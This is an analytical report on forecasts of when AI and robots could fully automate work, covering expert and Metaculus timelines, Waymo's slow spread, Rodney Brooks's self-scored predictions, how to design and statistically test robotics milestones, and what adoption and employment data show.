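Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and advises against quoting a single median year. After combining the answers about tasks and occupations, he found a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes the answers much better than a single date does.

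### Wiring a house and folding laundry

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks. These forecasts are easier to interpret because we can picture what success would look like. Four of the tasks had median dates more than ten years away, and VentureBeat lists three that are useful here:

- installing the electrical wiring in a new home, 17 years away, or about 2040;
- proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, 22 years away, or about 2045;
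- solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, or about 2050.

The researchers gave robots at least an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by 2033. In 2016 researchers had expected this by about 2022, but the laundry robots of early 2026 were still slower than people and failed on a quarter of harder items such as jeans.

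The wiring forecast covers only new homes, not the harder repairs in old ones. Even so, the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new home before it could prove publishable theorems, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox would suggest.

### Forecasts with and without a robot

Other forecasts set very different requirements, so their dates are hard to compare directly.

| Target | Physical work required | When people answered | Forecast |
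|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | None | By July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Assemble a model car | By July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | None | April–May 2026 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Robots that can build a PC (Metaculus) | One job | By June 2026 | August 2030 |
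| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

On Metaculus, about 1,800 people had forecast the first target and about 1,900 the second. They expected the system that has to assemble a model car to arrive about four years after the one that doesn't. This gap is an imprecise estimate of how long robotics will take, because the other tests in the two questions also differ.

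Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that this happens. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so their 50 percent date would be later.

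This panel expects AI to master office work later than Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can also build a model car. One reason is that the panel's target is much broader: AI must rank in the top tenth of professionals in every occupation covered, whereas the Metaculus question has only four tests. But HLMI covers all tasks, physical and non-physical, and AI researchers still expect it eight years before the panel's experts expect AGI. Differences between the groups, or in how they read the questions, must therefore matter a great deal.

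In April 2026 Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions about robotics, which are more useful for physical work because they are about specific results. In June, the estimate for the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030, though only 19 people had made forecasts. Forecasters said that the need to handle several components with millimetre precision could delay this, and that standard parts could bring it sooner. In February, robots could connect cables inside a PC only where the ports were easy to reach.

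In July, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks will sell for $20,000 by 2030. 1X already sells its NEO robot at that price, so the main uncertainty is probably what the robot can learn. A robot that slowly learned a few new household tasks might be enough for the question to resolve "yes" even if it couldn't replace many workers.

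Metaculus also has a question on whether robots will spread widely in US households before 2033. Another, *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, compares future employment in one group of physical jobs with 2025. Forecasters on that question cite union resistance and low labour costs as reasons automation may be slow. An employment figure is harder to dispute than a video of a robot, but it could fall in a recession or rise because people are moving house more often.

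### Software arrived early

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots could do this by the end of 2022. The respondents did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, until about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, well above the best human score. The model had more computing time than a student gets, but exam conditions can't explain a difference of 25 years.

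Something similar seems to have happened with code. The 2023 survey gave AI at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model by 2028. By June 2026, the coding agents in ENPIRE were already improving the software that trains robots, a somewhat different task but probably no easier.

These examples show that researchers can badly underestimate progress in software. But the laundry forecast from the same survey overestimated progress, so we can't subtract the same number of years from their forecasts for physical work.

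### From a driverless ride to ten cities

Driverless cars are the best precedent for a technology that spreads slowly after it has been shown to work in public. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. The public could not order fully driverless rides around Phoenix until five years later.

Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo operated in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He thought it would succeed, though it had pulled its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam across the north of San Francisco. Getting from one driverless ride to roughly ten cities had taken about 11 years, and Waymo still did not serve most of the country.

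Waymo's service also still needs people. Brooks describes agents whom passengers can call, gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open, and remote staff who can instruct a car that can't handle a situation, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. This doesn't mean that people are secretly driving the cars, but the service isn't fully automated, and how much labour it saves depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars.

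Driverless cars may be a better precedent for optimists than their slow start suggests, because a technology can disappoint people for a decade and then spread across a country in a few years. If the number of cities with driverless cars kept doubling every year, it would rise from 10 in 2026 to 80 in 2029.

### Brooks scores himself

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Most have the form "no earlier than". The table shows some of his predictions and his mid-2026 assessment of them.

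| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that gives an elderly person several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030 | Still open |
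| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 | Still open, and at risk of being too optimistic |

Brooks says nobody has shown a robot that can reliably do even one of the elderly care jobs he had in mind, such as helping someone in and out of bed. He also says that demonstrations of humanoid robots for the home take place on what are in effect film sets, with wide paths and no people in the way. He has unusual experience of how messy real homes are, because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. Physical Intelligence's robots have made progress by tidying bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but this doesn't show that they can cope with stairs and narrow passages.

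Brooks's record is impressive for someone who made these predictions when many people expected driverless cars within a few years. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have a perfect record so far. Brooks was right to reject the most optimistic forecasts, but his record is much weaker evidence about when these things will happen.

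The scoring also requires judgement. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even in a limited area. Many people would say that Waymo already does this. Brooks leaves the prediction open, presumably because he doesn't consider cars with remote helpers truly driverless. His stricter standard is relevant to full automation, but for passengers in 2026, the service had arrived at least six years earlier than he forecast. To his credit, he relaxed the same standard when he scored his prediction about 50 cities, which made that prediction more likely to be scored as wrong.

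### Would faster AI research solve robotics?

People who expect full automation soon usually expect AI to speed up its own development first. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, with AI rapidly improving AI.

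Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing the estimate, but Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying that it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The estimate also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, which could improve twice as fast without any progress toward robots that can do physical work such as pulling a cable through a wall.

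Amdahl's law applies to robotics too, so the benefit of faster research depends on how much of the remaining work has to happen in the physical world. Suppose the work would take 20 years at today's pace, and AI makes everything ten times as fast except physical experiments, data collection and repairs. The work then takes about 3 years if those physical steps make up 5 percent of the original 20 years, but more than 7 if they make up 30 percent and almost 15 if they make up 70 percent. Two people who both expect AI research to become ten times as fast could therefore differ by more than a decade on when the robotics work will be done.

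The evidence from 2026 is mixed. General AI models have improved at controlling simulated robots, which suggests that the physical share could be small, but they have trouble with delicate contact, which suggests that it could be large. An AI could also reduce the share by designing better experiments or running thousands of robots in parallel, though someone would first have to build them.

### How long would the robots take to spread?

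The second disagreement is about what happens once the robots work. A company can copy software almost immediately, but, as Denain and Rivière point out, robots are physical objects. Lee expects this stage alone to take 10 to 20 years.

Waymo's history supports longer estimates for robots that work among the public, since a mistake on a road can kill someone and a city can object to the service. A robot in an enclosed factory faces fewer of these problems, and its owner can start using it as soon as it saves money. Robots that do household electrical work are closer to the Waymo case, because they would work near families and leave behind wiring that could start a fire years later.

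AI Impacts deliberately left this delay out of its questions, which are about feasibility. If machines became able to do every task in 2042, as in the HLMI forecast, and took another 15 years to spread, people would still be doing some of the work until 2057. Someone who expects AI to solve robotics by 2030 but thinks Waymo is a good guide to the speed of adoption could still expect people to wire most houses in 2040.

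## Choosing and tracking milestones over time

A milestone is a result that someone describes in advance so that others can tell when it has happened. People who disagree about when robots will wire houses can use smaller, earlier milestones to learn who is right before 2040. The choice of milestone matters because AI has already passed several that turned out to have little to do with paid work.

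### What makes a milestone informative

Steve Newman, a software engineer, blames much of the trouble with milestones on proxies, which are tests people use because they are easier to judge than the ability they care about. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, his Second Thoughts post from when GPT-4 was new, gives the bar exam as one example. GPT-4 could pass it by drawing on a massive amount of memorised training material, but it lacked the memory and dependable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. The exam also gives candidates every fact they have to consider, while a client may leave out a decisive one.

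Driving in traffic is the actual job driverless cars are meant to do, and progress on it kept falling short of expectations, while progress on chess and exams often exceeded them. Newman doesn't think this is a coincidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because driving is also physical and dangerous, and either could explain the delay. Still, a task that somebody would pay for is a safer milestone, since a machine that reaches it has at least done something useful.

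A milestone should require more than one success, because the first time an AI does something can be a fluke or a stunt. In 1984, for example, a publisher brought out a book of stories and aphorisms by a program called Racter, and people found it interesting only because a computer had written it. For the physical world, Newman proposes that a robot should walk into a random house and do the laundry, and succeed consistently in several houses. Neither the robot nor its developers can have seen the houses before, but the owner may explain where things are, as they would to a house-sitter.

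This is a good test, but two people could disagree about what "consistently" means. A stricter version might have a tester choose 20 homes and leave a mixed load of washing in each. The robot would have to wash, dry and fold every load by the end of the day, with no more than one lost or damaged garment across all 20 homes. The threshold must not change once the tester has set it, and the developer should have no part in choosing the homes or judging the results.

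The result should also include the cost and every minute of human help. In her debate with Lee, Cotra asks why robots lack good hands, and whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. The answer would show whether the obstacle is money or a lack of know-how. Recording the price in a laundry test would make the same distinction. A robot that passed at $300 a load would be too expensive for most families, but its makers would only have to make it cheaper.

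### When the work changes

Milestones based on real work have a weakness that Newman calls self-pollution. Volunteers who write open-source software keep public lists of improvements they want. Suppose we measured AI by the share of open requests it can handle. People would use AI to clear the easy ones, so the requests left would always be those that AI can't do, and its score would stay near zero however good it became.

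Freelance markets have already changed in this way. *Who is AI replacing?* reports that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that is easy to automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better, so a test drawn from each year's new posts would get harder every year.

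Median prices can change because the mix of jobs changes. On the Ukrainian site Freelancehunt, the number of translation orders fell by 63.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the median order value doubled, according to Finance.ua's *Фриланс у 2026 році*. That could have happened without translators raising their prices. Suppose clients used to place six $10 orders for every four $20 orders, and AI then took over all the $10 orders. The median would rise from $10 to $20 even though the remaining clients paid the same as before.

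One solution is to freeze the tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does with its 240 projects. A frozen set allows fair comparisons between years, but its answers may leak into the training data of later models. Newman also describes David Glazer's suggestion to count the finished requests that AI handled without human help. For wiring, that would be the share of sockets fitted each year that robots installed by themselves. This figure would lag behind what the newest robots can do, but it would still include easy work after machines took it over.

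### How a demonstration can mislead

A high score may reflect training for the test. The SemiAnalysis report *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that sold robot arms to warehouses between 2015 and 2022. Some of them rebuilt the customer's site in their own laboratory and practised on the customer's own catalogue. This was sensible engineering, but the success rate at that site was a poor guide to performance at the next one.

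They also kept lists of items the robot was not allowed to pick. They added a new item if the robot failed on it five to ten times in a trial run, and a quarter of Amazon's catalogue ended up excluded. A robot that succeeded in 99 percent of its permitted picks would therefore successfully pick only about 74 percent of a typical set of items from the whole catalogue (0.99 × 0.75).

Changes made to a robot's surroundings are easy to miss in a video. Many mobile robots find their position from stickers that resemble QR codes, placed for example at a charging station or the top of a staircase. Warehouse operators put robot arms in the easy places, between two level conveyors, and kept people at the vertical racks. Redesigning a workplace is a legitimate way to automate it, as prefabrication is for house building, but the tester should list the changes and include them in the cost.

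People are even easier to overlook. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider remote supervision necessary for robots in current pilots, with one person per robot at first. The company is paying one worker for each robot even if the supervisor never touches the controls, so the house-building test's rule about counting people on standby should apply here too.

Editing can make a poor robot look impressive even when all the footage is real. If a robot succeeds once in ten attempts and the company films 30, the company has about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one good take to show viewers. A continuous recording solves this problem only if the company announces it beforehand. Otherwise, it could make 30 hour-long recordings and publish the best one.

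### How many trials prove reliability

Suppose a robot has a constant chance *p* of failing at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

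If a robot completes *n* attempts without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time therefore takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent would then take about 4,700 attempts.

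The table applies this to a one-hour demonstration without a failure. The connector and warehouse times come from robots described earlier, the parcel rate is one that Knuhtsen and colleagues use, and the socket time is invented. The last two rows need the exact formula because 3/*n* is too high when *n* is small.

| Task | Time per attempt | Attempts in an hour | Failure rate could still be as high as |
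|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a parcel | 6.5 seconds | 550 | 0.5% |
| Plug in a rigid connector | 27 seconds | 133 | 2.2% |
| Move a box from shelf to chute | 40 seconds | 90 | 3.3% |
| Fit a socket | 10 minutes | 6 | 39% |
| Do a load of laundry | 1 hour | 1 | 95% |

An hour of picking parcels without a mistake is decent evidence that a robot is reliable, while an hour of doing laundry without a mistake shows only that it can do the task. The trades are near the bottom of the table, which is unfortunate because mistakes in that work are expensive.

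The rule is also valid only if the testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If its makers quietly ran the whole test 20 times, they would have a 63 percent chance of passing at least once.

Repeated attempts in one place don't count as attempts in many places. If one home in ten has a washing machine that the robot can't open, 300 successful loads in a single home are unlikely to reveal the problem. For claims about unfamiliar homes, *n* is the number of homes tested. Even if the robot succeeded in twenty homes without a failure, it could still fail in 14 percent of unfamiliar homes.

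The last fractions of a percent matter because failures interrupt the work around the robot. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in early installations a person had to deal with about 40 percent of failed picks, and each stoppage lasted six minutes on average. At 550 picks an hour, an arm with a 99 percent success rate would lose 13 minutes of every hour. At 99.99 percent it would lose about eight seconds. Some companies found going from 99 to 99.99 percent almost as hard as reaching 99 percent, and every unfamiliar item set them back. Lee recalls the same difficulty with Waymo, whose software handled 99 percent of cases about ten years ago. It was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take, though people thought they could extrapolate.

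Showing that a robot is 99.99 percent reliable takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A parcel robot could complete them in 55 hours. A robot that fits sockets at ten minutes each would need 5,000 hours, though a fleet of 100 could finish in two and a half days if each worked 20 hours a day. The best evidence of reliability will therefore probably come from robots doing paid work. Their owners have the records and can choose what to publish, so an outside auditor would need access to all the records.

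### Levels of robot autonomy

Knuhtsen and colleagues propose five levels of robot autonomy. They describe each level by the robot's agency (perceiving, planning and reasoning) and dexterity (movement and handling).

| Level | What the robot can do | Stage in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Scripted motion | Repeat programmed movements where nothing changes | Standard in car and electronics factories |
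| 1: Intelligent pick and place | Recognise and grasp items in varying positions | In use at parcel centres |
| 2: Autonomous mobility | Plan a route and cross varied terrain | Early production, mostly for inspection |
| 3: Low-skill manipulation | Do simple jobs that tolerate errors and slow work | Early pilots in kitchens, laundries and factories |
| 4: Force-dependent tasks | Do delicate work that needs a sense of force, such as starting a screw on its thread | Research |

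The scale sensibly counts a robot as reaching a level only when its work is commercially viable, so a single video isn't enough. The description of Level 3 is also usefully specific. It says suitable jobs have plenty of room for error, little time pressure, a chance to retry, and no need to feel force or weight. These conditions distinguish folding towels overnight, which meets all four, from fitting a socket, which meets almost none.

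However, viability also depends on the job. In one of their estimates, ten Level 1 robots do the work of 23 people sorting parcels, and a robot's pick becomes cheaper than a person's after just over a year. In another, 11 such robots do the work of nine people picking mixed online orders, and their picks take three and a half years to become cheaper. None of the levels has a required success rate, speed or amount of human help. Investors also subsidise some of the remote operators, so a robot could look viable at prices that don't cover its costs.

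The levels also don't all have to be reached in order. A robot arm that handles parcels doesn't need to walk, and a four-legged inspection robot doesn't need to grasp anything, so Levels 1 and 2 could have arrived in either order. Level 4 is far too broad. It covers tasks from finding a phone in a pocket to plumbing and electrical work. Physical Intelligence's robots have inserted a key using only cameras for guidance, which might count as a small part of Level 4, but it would be odd to put them on the same level as an electrician.

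Most importantly for full automation, a higher level doesn't mean less human labour. One technician can look after up to 20 scripted robots, while a Level 3 robot in a pilot may need a supervisor of its own. Some "dark factories" at Level 0 need nobody inside except for repairs. The number of robots per supervisor would be useful to report alongside the level. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to rise from one to perhaps ten for Level 3 robots and to keep increasing.

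### What adoption and employment data can show

Tests measure what machines can do, but not whether anyone uses them. Adoption surveys are the simplest source of data on use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) collects several, including one of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In that survey, adoption is widespread and highest among US firms, and firms expect to use robotics and autonomous vehicles much more over the next three years. Surveys of individuals mostly find rising use, though some recent ones find that use at work has started to fall.

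These surveys count users but don't measure how much work AI does. A firm where one accountant drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has replaced its accounts department with AI could both answer "yes". Usage records are more detailed. With *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), OpenAI released data on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in almost 100 countries. The data can show which activities people use ChatGPT for, but not whether they used the answers or worked fewer hours as a result. Spending is harder to exaggerate than use, and in *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looks at firms' spending for signs that they are buying AI instead of labour.

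Employment data are closer to the question. The Stanford lab follows payrolls at 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million of the workers it tracks when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (those whose tasks language models could affect most) and by 2.0 percent in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Young workers did worse in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but there was no clear pattern where people work alongside it.

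The sample includes only firms that were present for all five years. It therefore misses any start-up that uses AI instead of hiring, which is where we might expect the largest effect.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gap AI caused. The Russian article *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026) summarises a January working paper which found that unemployment risk in exposed US occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford lab cites a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

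IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the credit insurer Coface and a French research group found no significant link between French vacancies and AI exposure before ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2026, within the same sector, each extra ten percentage points of exposure was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies. Jobs for experienced people suffered about as much as junior ones, unlike in the Stanford data. Coface's researchers say they can't isolate the effect of AI, but vacancies are worth watching because a firm can stop replacing people who leave long before it dismisses anyone.

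National totals are too coarse to settle this. Garicano points out in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that US unemployment is 4.1 percent, only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out. That is good evidence against mass unemployment so far, but the national rate would hide even a large change in a few occupations if the people affected found other work.

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 national indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it had found no evidence of such growth in seven, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. One of those two is capital's share of income, which should approach 100 percent if machines replace labour entirely. But this share has been rising for a long time, so another small increase is weak evidence of AI's effect. Growth in total factor productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain)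 has stayed near recent levels, and I would expect it to change if machines were replacing people on a large scale.

Freelance markets react faster than payrolls because clients can stop buying immediately. OpenAI and Upwork studied one such market in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (10 November 2026). Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) found that projects mentioning AI had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects of the same type and month. Posted hourly rates for the AI projects were only 1.5 percent higher, but their hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours. The samples differ, but longer projects would explain most of the larger budgets.

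These are correlations, and they cover only the work that clients still post, not the jobs they now do themselves with ChatGPT. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA looked for this missing work among nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed categories. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. UCLA Anderson Review explains that AI may make skilled and less experienced workers more interchangeable, which could lower pay even where the amount of work stays the same.

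The measure closest to full automation is human hours per unit of output, because it reaches zero only when machines do everything. It has to include the hours of supervisors, repairers and remote operators, wherever they live. Ημέρα's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) cites the nearest available figures, from the Burning Glass Institute. Since late 2022, employment in US finance, insurance, information technology and professional services has fallen by about 2 percent while real output has risen by about 16 percent, so workers per unit of output have fallen by about 16 percent (0.98/1.16 ≈ 0.84).

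At that pace, the labour needed for a given output would halve roughly every 15 years. But the figure counts workers instead of hours, and productivity in these industries would probably have grown without AI. Outsourcing could also lower the worker count without saving any labour. A change in the trend would be more informative than the level.

### Ten milestones

The table lists ten milestones, ordered roughly by how much of full automation each would demonstrate. The tests and thresholds are proposals, and several current values are rough.

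| Milestone | Test | Data source | Late 2026 | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole digital job | AI does all of one employee's work for three months, and the employer accepts it | Epoch AI's tests on its own work | 65% of requirements met; no model reached the staff standard | Staff standard in one kind of work |
| Office output with half the labour | Human hours per unit of output fall by half from late 2022 | Official output and employment statistics | About 16% lower, counting workers | 25% lower, counting hours |
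| Warehouse picking without help | 30,000 clean picks from a full catalogue | Audited robot logs | Over 99% reliable, according to interviews | 3,000 clean picks with no excluded items |
| Varied tasks at a table | 90% success on real robots with unfamiliar objects | RoboDojo's real-robot tasks | 12.8% for the best policy (July) | 50% |
| Laundry in unfamiliar homes | The 20-home test described above | Independent tester | No comparable test; robots fold basic laundry in the lab | One full load in each of five homes |
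| One building trade | Robots wire new houses from unfamiliar drawings | Electrical inspectors | Robots connect cables in plain view (February) | One room passes inspection |
| A whole house | The full house-building test | Independent tester and labour records | Machines print walls; people do most of the rest | A watertight shell with no human labour |
| A robot workforce | Robots do as much as 10% of the US workers whose jobs need at least medium strength | Shipments, speeds and repair records | At most 0.13% from one year's world production | 1% |
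| AI that needs few people | Thousands of people could sustain today's AI systems | A map of the AI supply chain | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A published count, then half of it |
| A sector without people | Output continues for a year after everyone leaves | Observed trials at working sites | Zero in every major sector | One site runs for 90 days, repairs included |

Some of these milestones could easily arrive out of order. If AI took over half of every office job but no job entirely, the second milestone would come before the first. The second could also come many years later than the first if employers were slow to use an AI that had already passed. Machines might build a whole house before any robot could wire one on site, if the cables were installed in the wall panels at a factory. Both might happen before a robot can do laundry in unfamiliar homes, because conditions can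 be controlled in a factory, while a family's home is different every day.

The robot workforce could grow early too, if factories bought many robots for a few simple jobs. Or it might hardly grow while the number of people AI needs fell sharply, which would fit Lee's expectations. We would need both figures to see that second pattern.

We may learn more from the time between milestones than from their order. If AI does a whole digital job and scores on real robots then rise within months, Cotra's view that brains are the main obstacle will look much stronger. If those scores barely rise for several years, robots probably need better bodies or more practice in the physical world, and the forecasts for every later row should move to later dates.
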